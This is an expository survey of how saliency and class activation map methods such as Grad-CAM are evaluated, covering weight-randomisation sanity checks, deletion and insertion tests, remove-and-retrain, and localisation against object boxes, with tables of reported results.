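If less similarity counts as better, a method can improve its result by adding noise. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) proved this for several measures. In SSIM, the covariance $q$ appears only in the numerator of the pattern factor. So for fixed averages and variances, and leaving aside negative covariances, the score is lowest when the covariance is zero, as it is for two unrelated patterns of noise. The same holds for rank correlation and for the mean squared difference between maps, which noise makes as large as possible.

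A method that returned random noise would be easy to detect because it would give a different map each time for the same network. Gradients are harder to judge because they are the same each time but, in deep ReLU networks, vary from pixel to pixel much as noise does. Binder and colleagues think this variation helps explain why plain gradients do so well in the weight test. In their experiments, Guided Backpropagation did badly in that test but clearly beat plain gradients when the researchers blurred the highlighted regions and measured the fall in the network's output.

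Binder and colleagues accept that scrambling a network's weights should change its explanations. They would use the weight test to decide whether a method responds to the weights at all, but they object to ranking the methods that pass by how much their maps change. Their criticism of noise applies less to Grad-CAM than to plain gradients, since Grad-CAM averages its gradients and displays them on a coarse grid.

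### Signs and multiplication by the input

Comparing maps by their absolute values can hide a complete reversal. If scrambling turned the map for $c$ into −12 and −4 in the top row and 4 and −4 in the bottom row, the evidence at every position would have changed sign. The rank correlation of the signed values would be −1, but that of the absolute values would be 1.

This affected the results for integrated gradients. According to Binder and colleagues, Mukund Sundararajan and Ankur Taly replied to the original work that integrated gradients pass the cascading test if the signs are kept. The results of Adebayo and colleagues agree: on Inception v3, the signed correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they scrambled the top layers, while the correlation of absolute values stayed high. They reported both correlations but drew a different lesson from the gap, which was that a person could still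 make out the bird in the maps and might mistake a map from a scrambled network for a good explanation.

Clipping, as in Grad-CAM, also discards signs, but a map and its sign-reversed version still differ after clipping. The clipped map for $c$ has 12 and 4 in its top row and 0 and 4 in its bottom row. After the reversal, only the bottom-left value is positive. Comparing the maps before clipping preserves the signs, and for a pooled linear head it also removes the similarity that active regions create on average.

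The outline of the bird survives because integrated gradients multiply the gradient by the image. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, measured this effect by leaving out the multiplication. Without it, SSIM on an Inception network with scrambled weights was about half as high. The rank correlation was close to zero from the first step with or without the multiplication, so the two measures again gave different results.

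Kokhlikyan and colleagues repeated the test on BERT, a language model they trained to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. Scrambling its weights changed the explanations whether or not they included the multiplication. BERT represents each word as a long list of numbers, and the researchers added up the scores over this list, so positive and negative scores could cancel. A method that fails the test on photographs may therefore pass it on text.

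They advise users to compare explanations with and without the multiplication. A class activation map doesn't allow this comparison, because without the activations it would be uniform. But one can measure how much of the likeness comes from the input. *GNN-VIEW* compares the trained model's explanation with the random model's, and then compares each with the input. If both explanations resemble the input, that explains why they resemble each other.

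### When the image has only one object

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images can also make a method fail the test. An MNIST picture contains one digit on an empty background. A trained network should use the digit, and a random network also responds to it because the picture contains nothing else. Both maps may then correctly highlight the digit, so their similarity can't be used to judge the method. ImageNet photographs often have a single object near the centre, so they might cause the same problem. In causal inference terms, the task is a confounder because it influences both what the trained network learns and which images the test uses.

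They designed tasks for which the correct map would differ from a random network's. In one, the network had to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. In another, each image contained a digit and possibly a rectangle or a circle. One network was trained to classify the digit and a second to classify the added shape. A third task joined pairs of small ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon. The label always came from a fixed group of five classes, which included espresso, so a network had to learn to ignore the other photograph. A ResNet-18 reached about 77% accuracy on these pairs.

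Guided Backpropagation also passed in these tasks. Its map for the ResNet-18 highlighted the espresso, whereas its maps for a random network and for one without the extra training highlighted both photographs. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the weight test gives no reason to prefer plain gradients to Guided Backpropagation, and that a test both methods pass may be too weak to be useful.

Their evidence consists mainly of example maps, and they didn't test Grad-CAM. The evidence shows that Guided Backpropagation can respond to training, which Adebayo and colleagues' results had seemed to rule out. But it doesn't make the method safe on ordinary photographs, where a user would still see nearly the same map for a trained network and a scrambled one. The confounder, a single object in the image, can make two maps look alike but can't make them differ. The changes that rank correlation detected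 in Grad-CAM's maps therefore still show that Grad-CAM depends on the weights.

### Activations that survive scrambling

Another objection, from Binder and colleagues, is that a network with scrambled upper layers still shares a lot with the original. If the remaining trained layers don't respond to a patch of lake or grass, no later layer can respond to it either, and a faithful map should stay dark there. They checked this on VGG-16 by keeping the lower layers and scrambling everything from layer 12 upwards. They drew the maps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the score back through the network and divides it at each unit among that unit's inputs. The outlines of a fish and the fingers holding it remained visible after the scrambling, while water and grass stayed dark.

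Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose a unit with random weights has two groups with the same number of inputs, and every input in one group is at least four times as large as any in the other. If the strong group's total contribution is positive, the probability that the weak group's total exceeds it is at most 7.8%. This limit rises to 25% if the weak group has 16 times as many inputs. The result covers only a single unit, but it has the same cause as the formula for the scrambled linear head, where the clipped map is brightest at the most active positions.

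ResNets retain even more, because each block adds its result to its input. When Binder and colleagues scrambled one convolution near the end of a ResNet-34, the 1000 class scores remained clearly correlated with the old ones, and the part of the LRP map that came through the unscrambled skip connection barely changed. The exact sum divides a class activation map in the same way, apart from the block's final ReLU. One part of each position's contribution comes from the block's input and stays the same, and the rest comes from the scrambled weights, so a map that changed completely would misrepresent the network.

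This explains why maps remain partly similar in the early steps of the cascade, or when only one layer is random. It defends Guided Backpropagation less well, because that method's maps hardly changed even when every layer was random and no trained activations were left. However, random filters still respond to edges, so even a completely random network responds differently to the outline of a bird than to the sky.

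Binder and colleagues suggest two changes to the test: measuring differences between maps only at pixels to which the unscrambled layers respond, or removing the part of the explanation that passes through unscrambled connections and comparing only the rest. Both make the test fairer, but they are hard to define in general or need adapting to each network design, whereas the original test applies to any network. Binder and colleagues also recommend dividing each map by the root mean square of its values instead of its maximum, because a single extreme pixel can determine the maximum.

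*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) compares both the maps and the calculations behind them. It describes the backward pass as a set of paths from the class score to the pixels, each with a probability, and measures the distance between the path probabilities of two networks. The distance is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if the networks share no paths. In the cascading test, the distance rose sharply with the first scrambled layer and then levelled off near the value for a fully random network. Some of the maps changed much less. On a vision transformer, the map from one of the paper's own methods still had a rank correlation of 0.45 in absolute terms after full scrambling. The paper counts this as a failure of the map, but the distance shows that the calculation had changed and that turning it into a picture lost that information.

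The same loss can occur in a class activation map. If scrambling changed the weights in the four-position example from 3 and −1 to 7 and 3, the map would have 28 and 20 in its top row and 12 and 20 in its bottom row. Software that rescales each map to run from 0 to 1 would display the same heatmap for both sets of weights. But the channels' contributions to the score would have changed from 6 and −2 to 14 and 6. With a pooled linear head, these contributions are easy to compare alongside the heatmaps.

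## Deletion and insertion tests: whether highlighted pixels change the score

Deletion tests remove the pixels that a map highlights and measure how far the network's output falls. Unlike randomisation tests, they change the image and not the network. If the map ranks the pixels well, the output should fall quickly. The basic version needs no annotations or retraining, so researchers often use it to rank new methods against old ones.

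### Deletion and insertion curves

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) describes a deletion test and an insertion test. The deletion test ranks the pixels by their value in the map, sets the highest-ranked batch to zero, runs the network on the altered image, and repeats with the next batch until no pixels are left. The result is the area under the curve of the class's probability against the fraction of pixels removed, and a lower area is better. The insertion test starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels in the same order, so a higher area is better.

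For example, the earlier network whose two channels copy the red and green values of a 2 × 2 image scores class $d$ higher than class $c$. The map for $d$ has 4 and 6 in its top row and 8 and 6 in its bottom row, so deletion starts at the bottom left and ends at the top left.

| Pixels removed so far | Score of $c$ | Score of $d$ | Probability of $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 6 | 73.1% |
| Bottom left | 6 | 4 | 11.9% |
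| Bottom left, top right | 5 | 2.5 | 7.6% |
| All but top left | 4 | 1 | 4.7% |
| All | 1 | 0 | 26.9% |

The area under the straight lines joining the five points is 0.19. Reversing the order gives 0.81, because the top-left pixel is then removed first, which raises the probability of $d$ to 95.3%. The map correctly shows that this pixel adds 1 to the score of $d$, but the pixel also adds 3 to the score of $c$. The curve plots the probability of $d$, which depends on both scores, while the map for $d$ leaves out the score of $c$.

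If insertion started from a black canvas, it would pass through the same images as deletion in reverse order, and the map for $d$ would get an insertion area of 0.81. Petsiuk and colleagues instead start insertion from a blurred image, because the classifier might classify an oval patch of restored pixels on a plain canvas as a balloon, and blurring makes this kind of error less likely. They found blurring too weak for deletion, because a good classifier can often infer what a small blurred region contains from its surroundings.

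*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) explains that the deletion test favours maps that sharply pick out a small important region, while the insertion test favours maps that cover more of the relevant area. When the paper's method used a finer grid, the deletion area improved from 0.097 to 0.090, but the insertion area worsened from 0.402 to 0.340.

On ImageNet with ResNet-50, Petsiuk and colleagues reported that RISE, their random-masking method, did better than Grad-CAM on both tests. Its deletion area was 0.108 compared with 0.123 (lower is better), and its insertion area was 0.727 compared with 0.677 (higher is better). When Rao and colleagues tested RISE on disconnected grids, it often highlighted photographs that had no path to the output. A method can evidently rank the pixels of ordinary photographs well by this measure and still highlight pixels that had no effect.

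### Average drop and increase in confidence

Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues, who proposed Grad-CAM++, used a single masked image instead of a curve. They multiplied the photograph by the enlarged map, so that dark regions of the map turned black, and ran the network on the product. If $Y_i$ is the class's probability for the full image $i$ and $O_i$ its probability for the masked one, then over $n$ images

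$$\text{average drop} = \frac{100}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\max(0,\, Y_i - O_i)}{Y_i}.$$

A fall from 0.8 to 0.4 is a drop of 50%. A smaller drop is better because the test keeps the highlighted region instead of deleting it. A companion measure, increase in confidence, is the percentage of images for which the masked version gets a higher probability than the original.

Average drop and the share of images where confidence rises can rank methods differently. On photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007, Grad-CAM++ had the smaller average drop (19.5%, against 28.5% for Grad-CAM), but Grad-CAM raised confidence in more images (21.4%, against 19.0%).

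A more serious weakness is that a map can do well by hiding very little. Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* with Fake-CAM, a map that equals 1 everywhere except in the top-left corner. They compared it with real methods on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The table gives their ResNet-50 results in percent. The second column is their measure of complexity, in effect the map's average brightness.

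| Map | Brightness | Average drop (lower is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 22.2 | 33.0 | 17.5 | 48.5 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 44.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 53.5 |
| Score-CAM | 42.1 | 8.6 | 13.3 | 54.2 |
| Fake-CAM | 100.0 | 0.4 | 38.1 | 38.7 |

Fake-CAM has an almost perfect average drop. It also increased the confidence in 47.5% of images, more often than any real method, presumably because blacking out a corner raises the probability about as often as it lowers it. Deletion and insertion tests reveal that its maps are uninformative, because they use only the order of the pixels.

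On a ResNet, Grad-CAM at the last layer is the class activation map without its negative values. It came last of the three real methods on all three tests, behind Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM, which lose the exact sum even in a global-average-pooled network. For average drop, part of the reason must be that the Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM maps leave about twice as much of the photograph visible. This can't explain the deletion and insertion results, because those tests depend on the order of a map's pixels, which doesn't change when the map is made uniformly brighter.

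*Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients* (2022) attributes the advantage of Grad-CAM++ to one step, discarding negative gradients. On a measure loosely based on average drop, where 1 means that two methods do equally well, Grad-CAM++ scored 1.24 and 1.27 against Grad-CAM in two comparisons. Grad-CAM with only its positive gradients scored 1.16 and 1.25. A map can therefore score better on the test by leaving out evidence against the class, even though that evidence is part of the calculation the map is supposed to explain.

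Poppi and colleagues penalise maps that hide too little by combining average drop with the map's brightness and how much the map changes when it is recomputed on the masked image. Score-CAM had the best combined score on VGG-16 and the ResNets, but Grad-CAM had the best on two ResNeXt networks. The score rests on the assumption that a good map is small, so it would penalise a correct map of a network that uses the whole scene.

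### Rankings that change between studies

Comparisons of the same two methods can give opposite results, even with the same network and measure. Three groups have compared Grad-CAM with Grad-CAM++ on VGG-16 and ImageNet validation images. The table gives the average drop in percent.

| Study | Images | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chattopadhyay and colleagues | Validation set | 46.6 | 36.8 |
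| Poppi and colleagues | 50,000 | 66.4 | 32.9 |
| Dekdegue and colleagues | 2,000 | 16.9 | 21.1 |

Sampling is unlikely to explain a fall from 66.4% to 16.9%. Differences in how the software scales the maps could explain it, because the test multiplies the image by the map's actual values. For example, squaring every value in a map that runs from 0 to 1 would keep the pixels in the same order but darken most of the photograph.

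Another result from Dekdegue and colleagues suggests that implementation matters. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, they report an average drop of 26.3% for Grad-CAM and 22.5% for XGrad-CAM. The two methods produce the same map at the last layer of a standard ResNet-50, by the proof for pooled linear heads, so the gap must come from something else, such as the choice of layer, a change to the end of the network or the code.

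In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data*, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026) trained a small network to recognise 38 hand signs and compared maps on 200 images, using a random ordering of the pixels as a control. Grad-CAM performed best by a wide margin.

| Map | Deletion area | Insertion area | Average drop | Increase in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.081 | 0.888 | 53.7% | 7.5% |
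| Grad-CAM++ | 0.110 | 0.774 | 97.4% | 0.5% |
| Random order | 0.211 | 0.605 | – | – |

This network has several fully connected layers after pooling, so neither map sums to the class score. Ahmed and Syfullah attribute the gap to the size of the highlighted regions. Their Grad-CAM++ maps fitted tightly around the fingers, while their Grad-CAM maps covered the whole hand and a little beyond. In Poppi and colleagues' experiments, Grad-CAM++ had the larger maps and the smaller drop. In both studies, the method whose maps showed more of the image had the smaller average drop, though the method was different in each. Grad-CAM also has the better deletion and insertion areas in Ahmed and Syfullah's study, so its lead there isn't due only to brighter maps.

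Deletion results also depend on the network. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, deleted the most highlighted 5% of pixels and measured the fall in the predicted class's probability, so a larger fall is better in this test. For each network, they drew 1,000 ImageNet photographs at random and kept those it classified correctly. Their method, also called CASE, removes the part of a class's gradient shared with the classes the network most often confuses with that class.

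| Map | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-201 | ConvNeXt-Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.133 | 0.136 | 0.113 | 0.192 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.102 | 0.140 | 0.124 | 0.187 |
| Ablation-CAM | 0.135 | 0.134 | 0.114 | 0.170 |
| Score-CAM | 0.147 | 0.135 | 0.125 | 0.206 |
| LayerCAM | 0.154 | 0.141 | 0.125 | 0.169 |
| CASE | 0.132 | 0.141 | 0.116 | 0.205 |

LayerCAM ranks first on VGG-19 and last on ConvNeXt. On ResNet-50 the six methods differ by at most 0.008, while the standard deviation across images is about 0.25. None of the other five differs significantly from CASE there. The paper's text lists Grad-CAM++ among the methods that beat CASE on VGG-19, but in its table Grad-CAM++ has the smallest fall of any method.

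The test is also narrow because a 5% budget covers the area of only about two and a half cells on a 7 × 7 grid. Its result depends on where the map peaks and not on how it ranks the rest of the image.

### Images unlike the training data

A network's output may fall after a deletion because the deleted pixels held evidence, or because the altered image is unlike anything in the training data. The second effect can be large, as the earlier experiments with black squares showed. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured it in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with a constant colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. A new ResNet-50 trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.5%, so most of the information was still there, but the original network could not use it.

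The choice of fill can therefore decide the outcome. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) studied this with a transformer that sorts breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. They deleted patches in steps of 5% and replaced them with black, white or the darkest value in each scan, or used attention masking. The black and white values were far outside the range of the scans. Attention masking stops the network from attending to the deleted patches, so it needs no replacement value. A smaller area under the deletion curve is better.

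| Order of deletion | Black | White | Darkest value | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |

When black patches cover the deleted regions, HiResCAM appears no better than chance, and the methods all score about the same. The patches seem to disrupt the network so much that the order of deletion hardly matters. When attention masking removes the regions instead, HiResCAM is clearly better than chance but clearly worse than Grad-CAM. HiResCAM's exact sum doesn't apply to this network, because another transformer combines the slices of the scan before the final prediction.

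The result also depends on whether a map is specific to one class. Poolpol and colleagues averaged each method's maps over the three classes, using absolute gradients so that evidence for and against a class would not cancel. With attention masking, this raised Grad-CAM's deletion area from 0.336 to 0.475, close to chance, but HiResCAM's only from 0.417 to 0.421, which reversed the order of the two methods. Comparing a class-specific map with a general one can therefore favor the class-specific map because it is computed for the class whose score the test tracks. The researchers say that patch size and the choice between the predicted and the true class can also affect a test, but they varied neither. Their classifier was only 57% accurate, and they used 116 test scans.

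Convolutional networks have no equivalent of attention masking, so the usual remedy is to replace deleted pixels with a softer fill. Blurring avoids hard edges but leaves some of the evidence in place. ROAD, which Poolpol and colleagues cite as a response to the problem with fixed values, replaces the deleted pixels with values meant to keep the image close to the training data.

### Removal followed by retraining

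Hooker and colleagues proposed a more thorough remedy called ROAR (remove and retrain). For every image in the training and test sets, they replaced the most highlighted 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the average colour. They then trained networks from scratch on the altered images and measured their accuracy. Since these networks learn that the filled pixels carry no information, a fall in accuracy should mean that the deletion removed useful evidence.

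"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" first tests retraining after feature removal on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carry information about the label. The test removes features in ranked order, with those four ranked last, the worst possible order. Accuracy still fell quickly without retraining, as if the ranking were good. When the model was retrained after features were removed, accuracy held steady until 75% of them were gone and the removal reached the informative ones.

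On three sets of photographs, plain gradients, Guided Backpropagation and integrated gradients did no better than ranking pixels in a random order. Two methods that combine many noisy gradient maps did much better. The study didn't include class activation maps. Adding a method to the test takes a lot of computation because it requires training five networks for every level of deletion.

Later experiments also tested Grad-CAM on CIFAR-10, a set of very small photographs. In *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019), Grad-CAM was among the best methods, while integrated gradients did poorly even though its values add up to the change in the output. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) also found that Grad-CAM did slightly better than the paper's own method. The researchers suspected that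 smoothness was the reason, and when they smoothed their own maps, the difference largely disappeared.

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) describes this as a persistent bias towards blurry maps, in ROAD as well as ROAR. The likely cause is that neighbouring pixels resemble each other. The new network can recover scattered missing pixels from their neighbours, but removing the highest values of a smooth map takes out whole regions, including the neighbours. Grad-CAM's coarse grid gives its maps this advantage regardless of where their values come from.

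Retraining also changes what the test measures, because the new network can rely on evidence that the original one ignored. For the classifier that recognises trains by their tracks, a correct map highlights the tracks. If the tracks are removed, a new network could learn to recognise the locomotive and lose no accuracy, so the correct map would fail the test. Hooker and colleagues accept that redundant evidence can hide a good ranking in this way, and test several levels of deletion partly for that reason. Srinivas and Fleuret add that the positions of the missing pixels are themselves a clue, since a bird-shaped hole still indicates a bird.

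### Why an exact map need not score best

A class activation map divides the score among positions, but a deletion test changes pixels, and each pixel can affect many positions. Suppose an image has three pixels, all equal to 1, and the network computes the map's value at each of three positions as a weighted sum of those pixels. Each row of the table shows how much each pixel contributes to one position.

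| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Map value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Position 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Position 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total taken from the pixel | 1 | 5 | 0 | 6 |

The map shows the row totals, 3, 1 and 2, and their mean is the class score of 2. Deletion depends on the column totals, 1, 5 and 0. Deleting pixels in the map's order (1, 3, 2) lowers the score from 2 to 1.67, leaves it there, and then lowers it to 0, for an area under the curve of 1.44. Deleting pixel 2 first, then 1 and 3, would give 0.44. The map is exact, but it ranks pixel 2 last because most of that pixel's influence reaches the score through the other two positions.

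The exact sum still applies to the altered image if one computes its map afresh. With $x'$ for the image after the deletion,

$$S_c(x) - S_c(x') = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \bigl( M_c(i; x) - M_c(i; x') \bigr).$$

The score falls by exactly the average difference between the maps before and after the deletion, so comparing them shows which positions the deletion affected. In the example, deleting pixel 2 changes the map from 3, 1 and 2 to 1, 0 and 0. The original map alone can predict the fall only under the independence assumption, which Karjauv's occlusion results support much better for some cells than for others.

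In real networks, regions interact. The best two regions to delete together may not be the two that matter most separately, so no single value per pixel can capture every effect. This gives an advantage to methods that search directly for a good order of regions. A greedy search tries each remaining region, keeps the one that helps most, and repeats, which takes 2,080 masked images for a photograph divided into 64 regions. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* that such searches perform best on insertion and deletion tests.

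Even a greedy search can miss useful combinations of regions. In one example from Gu and colleagues, where the task was to explain a language model's answer about an image, choosing the first regions together rather than one at a time raised the insertion area from 0.772 to 0.889. These search methods optimise nearly the same quantity the test measures, whereas a class activation map comes from a single pass through the network and uses no masked images.

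## Comparisons with object outlines and human judgement

The oldest way to judge a heatmap is to check whether it covers the object. A program can do this if someone has drawn a box or an outline around the object, and survey workers can do it by eye. Unlike deletion and randomisation tests, neither method alters the image or the network. But an outline only shows where the object is, and the network may have used other parts of the image.

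### Boxes drawn from class activation maps

Zhou and colleagues introduced class activation maps partly as a way to find objects with a network that had never trained on their locations. This task is called weakly supervised localisation. They kept the parts of the map above 20% of its maximum, took the largest connected piece, and drew the tightest box around it. The standard rule compares the predicted box $P$ with the labelled box $B$ by their intersection over union (IoU):

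$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area of } P \cap B}{\text{area of } P \cup B}.$$

A predicted box counts as correct if its IoU with the labelled box is at least 50%, so a predicted box that lies entirely inside the labelled one must cover at least half of it.

The network makes five guesses per image, each with its own box, and succeeds if one has both the right class and a correct box. On the ImageNet validation set, the best of Zhou and colleagues' networks, a modified GoogLeNet, failed on 43.0% of images. The right class was missing from its five guesses for 13.2% of images, so bad boxes accounted for the other 29.8 points. The same network with max pooling failed on 45.3%, which fits the idea that averaging leads a network to find more of the object. The original GoogLeNet classified images better than the modified one but failed on 49.3%. Zhou and colleagues attribute the higher failure rate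 to its coarser grid of 7 × 7 positions.

On the test set, the error was 42.9%. It fell to 37.1% with a tight and a loose box for each of the top two classes and a loose box for the third. This rule was chosen because it had helped on the validation set. A GoogLeNet trained on labelled boxes had an error of 26.7%. The maps came surprisingly close to the 34.2% error of an AlexNet trained on boxes, though AlexNet was an older and weaker network.

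### Re-testing the later gains

Class activation maps are often brightest on an object's most distinctive part, such as a duck's face, so boxes drawn from them are often too small. Several later methods changed training to spread the maps over more of the object. Hide-and-Seek hides random patches of the training images, ACoL and ADL erase the strongest features, SPG trains the network on rough masks made from its own maps, and CutMix pastes patches from one image into another. By 2019, the best published localization accuracy for a single guess had risen from 43.6% to 48.7% on ImageNet, and from 49.4% to 62.3% on a dataset of 200 bird species.

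Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, found that these gains were mostly illusory. One cause was the threshold for drawing the box. Suppose an object fills the first three of five cells in a row, and the map's values are 10, 4, 3, 1 and 1. A threshold of 20% of the maximum selects exactly those three cells. If another method produces the squares of these values, the same threshold selects only the first cell, and the IoU falls to a third. But the second map ranks the cells in the same order, and a threshold of 5% would give a perfect box.

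The other cause was hidden supervision. Researchers had used images with labelled boxes, sometimes the test images themselves, to choose thresholds and training settings. Choe and colleagues gave each method the same small set of annotated images for tuning, 30 random trials of its settings, and its own best threshold. They also added two baselines. One is a blob in the middle of the image, which involves no learning. The other is a simple network that uses the annotated images, five or ten per class, for training instead of tuning. The table gives percentages averaged over three networks. Scores for the first two datasets are the share of correct boxes when the class is known, and scores for OpenImages, which has pixel outlines, are average precision over pixels.

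| Method | ImageNet | Birds | OpenImages | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class activation map | 63.5 | 68.8 | 59.1 | 63.8 |
| Hide-and-Seek | 63.4 | 70.7 | 57.8 | 64.0 |
| ACoL | 62.1 | 68.2 | 58.4 | 62.9 |
| SPG | 63.5 | 66.0 | 58.6 | 62.7 |
| ADL | 62.1 | 70.8 | 58.2 | 63.7 |
| CutMix | 63.8 | 68.4 | 59.5 | 63.9 |
| Trained on the annotated images | 66.3 | 92.0 | 68.7 | 75.7 |
| Blob in the centre | 52.5 | 59.7 | 45.8 | 52.3 |

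The largest average gain over plain class activation maps was 0.2 points. A longer follow-up, *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2020), also found little improvement. On ImageNet, the maps beat the centre blob by only 11 points, so much of their score comes from photographers' habit of putting the subject in the middle.

Choe and colleagues also argue that class labels alone can't solve the problem in general. Suppose a patch showing a duck's head comes from a duck photograph with probability 0.9, a patch of water with probability 0.6, and a patch showing a duck's feet with probability 0.5. Even a map that gives these probabilities exactly is brighter over the water than over the feet, so a threshold low enough to include the feet also includes the water. A threshold can outline the object perfectly only if every part of the object is stronger evidence for the class than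 any part of the background. As one remedy, they suggest adding photographs of water without ducks to the training data.

Users may not have even a small annotated set. Murtaza, Belharbi and colleagues (2024), in *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, chose the trained model using only class labels and the threshold from the image itself, which made localisation markedly worse. When they used automatically generated boxes instead, localisation returned to a level comparable to that with hand-drawn boxes.

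### Localisation in 2025 and 2026

The best results now come from methods that locate the object separately from classifying it. *TriLite* (Sabaghi and Oramas, 2026) uses a vision transformer pretrained on 142 million unlabelled images and keeps its weights fixed. One small branch predicts the class from the class token, and another sorts the image patches into foreground, background and ambiguous regions. Together, the two branches have fewer than 800,000 trainable weights for ImageNet. When the class is known, 77.9% of TriLite's boxes are correct, compared with 75.0% for GenPromp, which uses an image generator and has over a billion parameters.

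Sabaghi and Oramas list class activation maps at 59.0% on ImageNet and 55.1% on birds, and TriLite at 98.5% on birds. The gap on birds overstates the progress, because Choe and colleagues had measured 71.1% for class activation maps on the same bird dataset, using the same type of network and a well-chosen threshold.

TriLite's map can't explain its label the way a class activation map can, because the branch that produces the map isn't used to predict the class. The map's precision can also make its boxes less accurate. When tree branches hide part of a bird, the highlighted region breaks into pieces, and the box around one piece is too small. Drawing a single box around all the pieces raised accuracy by 0.7 points.

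*Beyond Softmax* (2025) adds a second branch to an ordinary classifier, with a sigmoid instead of a softmax, to make the maps cover more of the object. On VGG-16, this raised the share of correct boxes by 0.03 percentage points for class activation maps and by 10.41 for Grad-CAM. On Inception v3, Grad-CAM's share fell by 1.17 points. At the last layer of a network with a pooled linear head, the two methods differ only in scale and clipping, so Grad-CAM's large gain on VGG-16 probably comes from the choice of head, layer or scaling.

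### Does overlap measure faithfulness?

Draelos and Carin argue against using overlap with an object to judge whether an explanation is correct. The comparison assumes that the classifier used the object, and people draw heatmaps largely because they aren't sure it did. If a classifier recognises boats by the water, a correct map has a low IoU with the boat. Eshghi and colleagues likewise treat localisation and faithfulness as separate criteria.

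Draelos and Carin's measurements show that overlap with object outlines can be higher for the less faithful map. In their modified ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121, HiResCAM provably gives each position's contribution and Grad-CAM does not. Draelos and Carin compared both methods with the object outlines in PASCAL VOC 2012, choosing the best threshold separately for each method, class and network. Grad-CAM had the higher average IoU, at 31.8% against 29.1% on the ResNet and 29.4% against 28.9% on the DenseNet.

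They suspect that averaging the gradients spreads the map over more of the object than the network used. This can't be the full explanation, because Grad-CAM's errors can evidently also move the map off the object. On the DenseNet, Grad-CAM's maps differed most from the true contributions for aeroplanes and birds, and for those two classes they overlapped the object less than HiResCAM's did, by 4.9 and 6.0 points.

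Draelos and Carin also showed crowd workers 250 pairs of maps from the ResNet, side by side and without the methods' names. Five workers compared each pair for size, smoothness and focus on the labelled object, which gave 3,750 answers from 42 people. Workers more often chose Grad-CAM as smoother or rounder in all 20 classes, as better focused in 18, and as bigger in 16. The table shows some of their answers and the measured overlap, both in percent; the remaining workers saw no difference in focus.

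| Class | IoU, Grad-CAM | IoU, HiResCAM | Chose Grad-CAM as better focused | Chose HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sofa | 36.3 | 28.3 | 80 | 13 |
| Person | 29.4 | 23.5 | 65 | 22 |
| Train | 41.5 | 43.0 | 62 | 16 |
| Bird | 29.4 | 30.9 | 61 | 26 |
| Potted plant | 19.5 | 15.0 | 40 | 45 |
| Bus | 48.3 | 45.6 | 38 | 47 |

Draelos and Carin regard such surveys as a rough estimate of overlap, but workers' preferences didn't always match the measured IoU. Workers preferred Grad-CAM for trains and birds, even though HiResCAM had the higher IoU for those classes. The reverse happened for potted plants and buses. Some of these mismatches may be due to chance, since there were only about a dozen pairs per class on average. The size and smoothness of the highlighted areas may also have influenced the answers about focus.

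### When overlap is informative

Overlap is more useful when there is independent evidence that the network relies on the object. In the images of geometric shapes on *Where's Waldo?* backgrounds, for example, highlights outside the shape are probably errors. Gaps inside the shape may not be errors, because the network may use only part of it.

Draelos and Carin point out that if the map is exact, its overlap with the object is evidence about the network. They conclude from HiResCAM's low IoU that their two networks made some use of the background. IoU alone is weak evidence for this, because a map confined to a quarter of a dog scores 25%, and so does a map that covers the whole dog and an area of grass three times as large. Only the second map suggests that the network used the background.

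Measures that ignore the object's full extent separate these cases better. *Spatial Supervision Without Attribution Optimization* (Liang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used several measures on an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on birds. The brightest point of the map fell inside the bird's box in 96.6% of images, and 78.8% of the map's total lay inside it. The box score (the share of correct boxes at the best threshold, averaged over required IoUs of 30%, 50% and 70%) was only 58.4%. So the network usually responded to the bird, but its maps matched the bird's extent poorly.

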